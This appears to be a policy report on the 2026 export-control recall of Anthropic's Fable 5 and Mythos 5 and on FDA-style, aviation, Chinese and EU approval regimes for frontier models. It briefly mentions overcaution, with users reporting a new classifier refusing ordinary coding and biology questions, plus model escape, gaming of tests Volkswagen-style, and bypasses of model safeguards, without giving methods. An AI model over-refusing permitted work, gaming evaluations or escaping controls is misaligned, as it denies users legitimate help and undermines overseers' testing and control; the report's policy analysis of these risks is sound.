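The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos, the less protected model, without a license, but not Fable, the more protected one. That looks backward if the danger lies in what a model can do, but it makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. It had a list of the organizations using Mythos, whereas Fable was open to the public.

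Axios reported on June 27 that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve Fable 5's return, though other parts of the government had already judged it safe (*Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated June 30. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, first on its own platforms and soon afterward on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. It restored access to Mythos 5 more gradually. Exporting the model no longer required a license, but Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

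The controls were in force from June 12 to June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) therefore gives the length of the episode as 18 days. Other sources give 19 because they count to July 1, when customers could use Fable again. The approved American organizations could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the answer is too vague to help an attacker. (CyberScoop reports 99.9 percent, which is more than Anthropic claimed.) Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had tested. The figure covers only this technique, so it is weak evidence of how the model would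 hold up against a different one.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic warned that it would flag ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, but did not say by how much. Within days, some users complained that Fable had become more restrictive about coding and would not answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked routine defensive work.

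CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong," though this too rests on the company's word. If so, the Commerce Department forced a model off the market while its own experts thought well of the safeguards. That would be awkward for the government, because Kessler named CAISI when Congress asked who had assessed the risk. The two judgments could still be compatible if officials believed that even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model like Mythos, but the government has not made that argument in public.

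Anthropic also promised to meet three conditions in the June 30 letter, according to DW, which cites a copy seen by Reuters. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department might reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments," Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters.

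The company's own list is more detailed. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promises to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promises to assign staff to work with the testers, supply computing power for government research, and notify officials of significant bypasses of the safeguards. It describes the industry standard it hopes to develop with the government as voluntary. For Anthropic, "voluntary" means less than usual, because it made these promises just after the government had shown that it could shut down the company's best products.

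Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The classifier addressed the reported fault, and the promises addressed the complaint that Anthropic had not taken the government seriously. An outsider cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

### A recall without published criteria

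The letter took the form of an export control but worked as a product recall. Customers already had the product when somebody reported a defect, and the seller withdrew it under government pressure, repaired it and put it back on sale. The licensing procedure in the letter seems to have played no part in the outcome. Lutnick ended the controls by removing the requirement after private negotiations, and he used the language of product approval when he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5."

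The export control worked as a fast recall, with both models offline about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call that Anthropic describes. That speed would have been valuable if Amazon's finding had been as serious as officials believed, and few regulators could have matched it under a procedure that required notice and a hearing.

The government never published a standard for deciding whether the model was defective or whether the repair was good enough. Four House members from both parties asked for one on June 18. In their letter, posted in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other available models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane found that the June 30 letter did not settle the matter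 either, because it gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The most developed attempt at a standard is a scale for the severity of bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale is meant to guide companies' responses, and the Commerce Department is not obliged to use it.

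The recall has nonetheless affected companies that never received a letter. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review in the executive order. Lutnick said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic again because "they've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Another developer that discovers a bypass in its own model has little guidance. It knows that one unnamed official set the threshold at Mythos's level of ability and that Fable returned after Anthropic had blocked one technique more than 99 percent of the time, but not whether 95 percent would have been enough.

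## How does FDA approval work, and which parts fit a frontier model?

Unlike the Commerce Department in the Fable 5 case, the FDA has a published standard for approving medicines, a timetable, a written record and an appeals process. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean this drug approval process, but the agency's rules for medical devices are better suited to products that keep changing.

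### A drug's path to market

A company first tests a new compound on animals, and most compounds go no further. Before giving one to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application with the FDA, containing the animal results and the plan for human trials. The trial may begin if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days and a local ethics panel, called an institutional review board, approves it. The board must also make sure that participants understand the risks and have consented.

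Trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find its most common side effects and how the body breaks it down. Phase 2 gives it to up to 300 patients with the disease, and controlled trials compare these patients with similar patients on a placebo or another treatment. If the drug seems to work, the company and the FDA try to agree on the design of Phase 3, which tests it on several hundred to about 3,000 people. The trials usually take several years, much longer than the FDA's review.

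The company then files a New Drug Application with every study it has run, including the animal tests. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a guide for patients, the agency can refuse an incomplete application, and otherwise has 6 to 10 months to decide. A physician and a statistician review the clinical data, and a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, altered or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision, sometimes after a public meeting of outside experts, and the company can appeal.

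Since 1992, companies have paid fees toward the cost of drug review, and in return the FDA has accepted target dates for its decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data has been over $4 million in recent years. But the fees do not guarantee enough reviewers. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025. If the FDA misses a target date, the drug still cannot be sold, because in 1962 Congress replaced the 1938 law's automatic approval with a requirement that the agency approve each new drug.

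The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. It defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA long read this as requiring two trials. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent trials.

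In 1997, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and a colleague announced that one trial would be the default, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). The agency had mostly been working that way already. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new drugs were most often approved on one study.

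Both officials have since left, and lawyers disagree about the draft guidance the FDA issued last summer. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says it makes one trial the default, while Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) says it does not explicitly endorse that. So the FDA is still arguing about how much evidence is enough, more than 60 years after Congress first required proof that drugs work, even though everyone in the argument knows how to run a trial and what it measures.

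The FDA also decides what a trial may measure. Under an accelerated program that began in 1992, a company can use a "surrogate endpoint," such as tumor shrinkage, in place of an outcome that patients care about, such as survival. The company runs a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale (BioSpace, *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*).

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use. The FDA and the company agree on a label that lists who should take the drug, the dose, and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company generally may not promote it for them.

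After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of harm, inspects factories and can require more studies. Companies are often slow to finish these studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

If a drug turns out to be unsafe or ineffective, the FDA can withdraw approval after giving notice and offering a hearing. The health secretary can suspend approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard. Companies usually recall dangerous drugs themselves. When a company resists, withdrawal can take years. The FDA gave Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

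### Devices, and software that changes after approval

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages, without review. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, usually need a clearance called a 510(k). Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

For a 510(k), the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, be as safe and effective as the old one, and have no differences in technology that raise new kinds of safety questions. The company often doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The danger is that small differences add up as each device becomes the basis for the next. DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip reached the US market this way in 2005, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too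 many patients needed repeat surgery.

A similar rule would save AI developers a lot of time on minor versions of an approved model. It would be much less useful for a new frontier model, because customers buy a new model for abilities the previous one lacked, and a regulator would want to examine those abilities.

Software raises a further problem because the manufacturer can change it every week. A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission. In December 2022 Congress created an exception called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks of each. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumors on X-rays could retrain it on new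 images, provided the new version missed no more tumors than the plan allowed.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 would have suited such a plan. Anthropic and a regulator could have agreed before release that the company could add a new classifier whenever someone found a bypass. The plan could have set the share of attempts the classifier had to block and the share of harmless requests it could refuse. Other developers would then also have known whether 95 percent was enough.

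### Where the FDA's power comes from

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation differs from other barriers to the market because it combines mandatory testing by the company with a ban on sale until the agency approves. Without the tests, the agency would have little to base its decision on, and the ban lets it stop a company from selling a drug that tested badly.

This combination changes how companies behave long before they apply. The FDA demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests, which cost far more than the review. Makary and his colleague put the price of one main trial at $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Drug companies earn more from new drugs than from old ones, so even a rich company needs the FDA's goodwill for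 its next product.

That last incentive should work on AI developers too, because they depend on new models and would need the regulator's approval again within months. But an AI developer can profit from an unapproved model by using it internally to write software or build its next model, while a drug company can't make money from a pill it can't sell. The FDA also gets help from doctors and insurers, since most new drugs require a licensed doctor's prescription and insurers don't usually pay for unapproved ones. No profession or insurance system does the same for AI.

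### Where a frontier model fits badly

Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. He and Ezell ask what conditions make the agency's drug rules workable and whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether the rules are a good idea.

A frontier model is hard to define as a product. The FDA approves a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval. The FDA can also easily tell what counts as a drug, because its *Drug Approval Process* defines one mainly by its intended use, such as treating a disease. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and developers and their customers can change its abilities by training it further or connecting it to other software. A law would have to specify which changes create a new product, and whether the developer or the customer who made the change needs approval. Frequent changes also make evidence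 hard to pool. The FDA can learn about a molecule from thousands of patients who take it, but an incident with one version of a model may be little evidence about the next.

Nobody knows how likely the worst harms from frontier AI are. A regulator may have no sound way to estimate their probability, and may not foresee some of them. A drug reviewer, by contrast, knows to look for liver damage, how to measure it and what usually follows. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

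A frontier model's risks can also spread beyond its users and even beyond the country that approved it. Someone could steal a model that never reached the market, whereas a drug that fails its trials goes unused and hurts nobody. Strict rules in one country also do little if a developer elsewhere builds the same model under looser ones. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because Europe once had weaker rules than the United States and moved toward the American standard.

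Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles the most serious. The first is enforcing rules on testing and release, though large training runs use so much computing power that officials may be able to detect them. The second, which they think may matter more, is that AI has no equivalent of the FDA's large samples and well-understood risks. They do not rule out approval. American drug law began in 1906 with powers only over products already on sale, and the power to block drugs before sale came later, with help from advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulation could likewise begin with registration, testing standards and incident reports, which might eventually show what an approval test should measure.

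A regulator that learns from experience may have to learn from a disaster, which the paper acknowledges is the main weakness of this advice. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then passed the 1938 law. Waiting for a disaster is a bad way to learn if the first AI disaster could be thousands of times larger.

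### A scheme built on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, partly because it borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer of a new airliner agrees with the FAA on a list of requirements, called a certification basis, and on plans for testing each one. Most requirements come from standing regulations and are very exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the runway. The FAA adds "special conditions" for unusual features, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

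The proposal would put a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge of four gates:

1. The developer reports its planned computation, and only models above 10^26 operations normally continue.
2. The regulator authorizes training, after checking the developer's predictions of test scores at set points during the run.
3. The two sides complete the certification basis and the test plan, and the developer submits the trained model.
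4. The regulator checks the test results and decides on deployment.

The developer has a reason to make honest predictions at the second gate. If it overestimates the model's ability, it has to pay for security it does not need, and if it underestimates it, the regulator may pause the training run. A pause would be likely if the model matched the world's best only a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly.

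The scheme would also save time by having both sides plan the tests while the model trains. Drug companies, by contrast, usually have to finish one trial before designing the next. The developer would submit test results as they became available, which the FDA allows some drug companies to do. For requirements too abstract to check with a single test, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that links several pieces of evidence to the requirement.

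The regulator would have full access to the model and would repeat a secret sample of the tests. *Certified Safe* proposes this to prevent cheating like Volkswagen's, which fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. After approval, a developer could keep selling the model while fine-tuning it to fix a fault, as long as the developer told the regulator and, for larger changes, repeated some of the tests.

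The scheme's gates are well designed, but the third has no list of requirements. *Certified Safe* says each requirement should be specific and testable, and that together they should cover all the risks, but it proposes none. It rates both writing the list and proving compliance as "deep" problems, meaning that approval regulation is not viable without much more work on them. So it largely agrees with Carpenter and Ezell about what is missing. The FAA can require a 1.2 percent climb gradient because engineers know what happens to an airplane that climbs less steeply, but nobody can yet set a similar number for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

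The second gate has less of this problem, because regulators already know how to inspect a data center's security. *Certified Safe* suggests that the scheme might at first review only release and add the training gate later. Starting with the training gate and adding release review later seems better, given the state of testing.

The computing threshold at the first gate would also need regular revision. *Certified Safe* notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If developers keep getting more ability out of less computation, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold.

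Aviation's safety record is good evidence that approval can work for complex machines, but *Certified Safe* overstates that record. The proposal counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, which leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified. *Certified Safe* itself says that Boeing hid what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers' honesty because it would have less experience of what to look for.

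Nuclear licensing offers another comparison. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that a reactor's developer needs permission to build it and then permission to operate it, and must include features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest requiring developers to isolate systems from outside networks and prevent models from escaping. Under the two-step nuclear process, a company can spend billions on a reactor without knowing whether it will be allowed to operate it. Since 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore also offered a combined license that covers both steps. An AI developer with permission to train would face the same uncertainty about release, but a combined license would be hard to write for a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

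### Taking a model through the drug process

Suppose a developer wants approval for a new general-purpose model that writes software and answers questions about biology. Customers will use it on the developer's servers. The table compares each step of drug approval with the closest step the developer could take.

| Step for a drug | Nearest step for the model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Tests on smaller or partly trained models | Partial: new abilities can appear late in training |
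| Permission to test on people | Permission to train, or to give outside testers access | Good |
| Consent of trial participants | None | No equivalent: victims of misuse never agreed to the risk |
| Safe dose | None | No equivalent: one answer may be enough to cause harm |
| Target population | None | No equivalent: customers can use the model for almost anything |
| Control group | The same task with an older model, or without AI | Partial |
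| Trial endpoint | Score on a test of dangerous abilities | No equivalent for disasters: nobody knows how scores relate to real harm |
| Application | Safety case | Good |
| Substantial evidence | None | No equivalent: experts have not agreed how much testing is enough |
| Label | Terms of use and safeguards | Partial: the list of uses is open-ended |
| Reports of side effects | Incident reports | Partial: criminals do not report misuse |
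| Withdrawal | Switching the model off | Good here, but impossible once people have downloaded the weights |

A frontier model has no defined target population, which undermines the use of drug-trial statistics. If 3,000 typical patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the FDA can be about 95 percent confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 such patients. (At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent.) A tester can easily send a model 3,000 requests, but attackers are not a random sample of users. They keep trying until a request works, and can then reuse and share it.

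Choosing an endpoint for a frontier model is hard because the regulator cares about damage in the world but can measure only what the model does in a test. A test score is in effect a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. The FDA accepts tumor shrinkage as a surrogate for some cancers because it has reason to expect that shrinkage predicts a real benefit. It can also require a later trial to confirm that benefit, whereas no one can run a trial to confirm whether a model helps terrorists.

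The regulator would also struggle to weigh benefits against risks. The FDA may approve a cancer drug with severe side effects because the patient who suffers them may also live longer. A frontier model's benefits and risks can fall on different people, since a model that helps a programmer in Ohio may also be used in a cyberattack on a hospital on the other side of the world.

A narrower application would be easier to judge. *Certified Safe* would vary the requirements with the planned deployment, so a model for trusted staff would face fewer bias tests than one for the public. If the developer asked to serve only named security teams, the regulator would have something closer to a target population. It could ask who the teams were, why they needed the model and how they would keep others out. The Commerce Department did something similar in June when it allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of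 organizations while Fable 5 stayed offline.

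## Which governments already review models before release?

China requires a government check before a company can offer a chatbot to the public. The United States asks developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily. The European Union lets developers release models without approval but can act against a model afterward. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release if their developers agree, but it cannot block their release.

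### What the American order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export controls on Anthropic's models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

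Under the order, a model's hacking ability determines whether it is a "covered frontier model." The agencies must develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set a threshold on it, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify. Latham & Watkins expects that developers will have to ask the government whether their models are covered, because the benchmark is secret.

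A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners," which may come well before the public release. The order doesn't say how long the model may stay with these partners, whom the government helps select. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a review ran past 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order when Trump signed it.

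### How the reviews have worked

The US government requested its first known delay of a model release before it had written any rules for its reviews. On June 26, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities, and was limiting the launch at their request. OpenAI had also told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

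An official told Axios that the White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials went over the final version with a larger group of companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies have had to work largely from memory, Axios reported in September (*Scoop*, 2026).

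Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings or familiar with the discussions. They told Axios (*Scoop*, August 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. If they are right, it may cover more than the hacking ability named in the order. During the review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

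Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, since a half-trained model may lack abilities the finished one has. It also means developers will learn of a serious problem when they have little time to fix it and the most to lose from a delay.

The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported a day later that the administration was considering including them. Critics have complained that the exclusion helps Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) replied that a voluntary scheme was never the right way to deal with Chinese models, and that restricting their use in the United States was a separate debate. He has a point, because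 a Chinese company with no interest in pleasing Washington has no reason to volunteer.

Secrecy also favors the companies that have seen the rules. Sources told Axios that the framework would probably leave out many firms with less advanced systems. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean." *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

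The public has learned little about the reviews themselves. In June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had still not resumed publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

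### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration added a second voluntary scheme on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the companies promise to supervise themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of supervision. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An external auditor would then assess the arrangements, and an independent board committee would oversee both the team and the auditor.

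On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around February 1, 2027.

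The administration's AI task force met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by December 31. The companies are also to announce by then how they will put internal controls in place, including controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

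An auditor hired under the accord will check a company's controls, but neither the auditor nor the Super Intelligence Force has to approve a model before the company sells it. The earlier review was also still voluntary in mid-November, when Representative Josh Gottheimer was promoting a bill to make it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The new Congress may at least get more information out of the administration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

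### Is the voluntary review a license in practice?

The order does not prohibit companies from releasing models without the review. The Next Web read it as letting companies decline without penalty, and Just Security argued that Trump could not have used the order to require a license, because it does not rely on a statute that permits one.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up involuntary licensing. He repeated the argument in late June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The post's disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views suggests that he has ties to the company, whose GPT-5.6 was on restricted release at the time. But Ball does not oppose government action on frontier AI. He thinks the administration is right to worry about catastrophic risks and regrets not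 doing more about them while he worked there.

Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that the government would therefore refuse every broad release of a model as capable as Mythos until it had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 returned on July 1 and the government approved GPT-5.6 a week later, both before the framework was finished. But his complaint still held, because other developers couldn't tell from the two approvals what the government would accept next time.

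The Cato Institute goes further and predicts that the government will probably retaliate against companies that refuse the tests. It mentions export controls and the "supply chain risk" designation, which the Defense Department has been fighting in court to put on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, also calls the scheme voluntary "in name only." It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use a secret review to favor friendly companies or demand changes to what a model says.

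De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, is less concerned with the label. She considers a security review before release reasonable in principle, and proposes five questions about it that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The answers below come from the public record.

| Question | What outsiders knew in early December 2026 |
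|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The benchmark and threshold are classified, and unnamed sources describe a vague definition |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no public rule on extensions or on what follows |
| Who gets early access? | The government helps choose, with no published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure |
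| What will the public be told? | No promise of any reports |

De Mooy points out that the government could answer the first question without revealing its tests. Export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so companies could work out their duties while officials kept their methods secret. On the second, she would let the developer release the model when time ran out, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. That default would make the review much less like a license.

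The administration responds by pointing to the text of the order, which calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. A White House official defended the secrecy by telling Axios that an unclassified document is not necessarily one "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. That is true, but it is a poor reason to keep rules from the companies that may need to follow them.

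The best test of the claim would be a developer that refused a review and released its model anyway, but neither the Cato Institute nor the Center for American Progress names one. Anthropic is not a clean example because, according to Cato, it claimed to have worked with government officials to test the model. The dispute was about withdrawing the model afterward. OpenAI did what the government asked, so its case shows only that a request can be enough.

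Kessler's remark to Congress that BIS has tools to use if developers avoid the review is better evidence. The threat to Anthropic is almost explicit. The company has promised the government early access to its models, and Commerce may reimpose the export controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

For Anthropic, the review is close to a license in practice, and OpenAI acted in June as if it were under the same constraint. This is much less true for the rest of the industry, because developers of open models and less capable systems can release without asking anyone. Even for the leading companies, the threat depends on export powers that a court might reject. If one of them released a closed frontier model without a review and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary, as stated in the order.

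The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order rules out an FDA-style agency for AI but also directs the government to build a benchmark for dangerous abilities, which any workable licensing law would need.

### China's filing system

Chinese law requires a check before release. The main rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect in August 2023 and applies to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities," the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators read this phrase broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot. Research, internal business use and services offered only abroad are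 exempt.

China's filing procedure works like an approval, because a company can't lawfully open its service to the public until the national regulator accepts the filing. The company first assesses its own model and gives the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its terms of service, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials try out the model themselves, and the provincial office then passes the application to the national regulator. An app that only connects to a model that has already passed goes through a lighter local registration.

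A technical standard from 2024, which a national standard has since built on, lists 31 risks to test for. They include calls to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic discrimination, theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The standard also sets numerical pass marks:

- At least 96 percent of 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data must be acceptable when people check them.
- At least 90 percent of the model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable.
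- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to answer, many of them on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and politics.

American developers lack published criteria of this kind. A Chinese company can run the tests in advance and estimate whether its model will pass. The last requirement is also sensible, because it prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

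But China's tests mainly check what a model says, whereas the American review examines what it can help someone do. The 2024 standard mentions malware and biological weapons as longer-term concerns but sets no pass mark for either. A model could therefore pass the Chinese tests and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network. China's experience is decent evidence that a government can review many models before release, but it provides little evidence about whether a government can recognize a dangerous one.

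The regulator publishes lists of the services that have passed. It had accepted 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. It does not publish the number of rejections, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

The rules regulate services to the Chinese public, so they do not clearly cover weights that a company posts for download. A developer in Hangzhou that uploads a model to a foreign website and runs no chatbot in China probably does not have to file anything. Another company that uses those weights for a public chatbot in China does have to file. Under the 2024 standard, companies building on someone else's model were also supposed to choose one that had already passed. This gives developers of open models a commercial reason to file, but they can still publish first. China and the United States have both left open-weight releases largely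 outside their reviews, even though these are the only releases that neither country can reverse.

### The European Union's powers after release

The EU's AI Act does not require official approval for general-purpose models, its term for models that can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

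The Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Because training usually ends well before release, the Commission will often learn about a model before customers do, but it cannot make the developer wait for permission to release it.

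On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, including through the model's API or source code. If necessary, it can request that the developer fix the model, restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

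A recall under the Act would resemble what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5, but the developer would have more protection. The Act lists the developer's duties and gives it a chance to respond, and the developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. These safeguards take time, so the Commission is unlikely to get a model offline nine hours after a phone call.

The Act also covers open weights, because it treats offering a free download as putting a model on the market. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission could make the developer of such a model stop distributing the weights in Europe, though by then thousands of people might have copies.

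## What would a licensing law for frontier models require?

The American review of frontier models is voluntary because no statute lets officials forbid a release until they approve it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills to create this power or something close to it. Any such law must specify which models it covers, who tests them and against what standard, and what happens if the regulator is late or acts in bad faith.

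### Four bills

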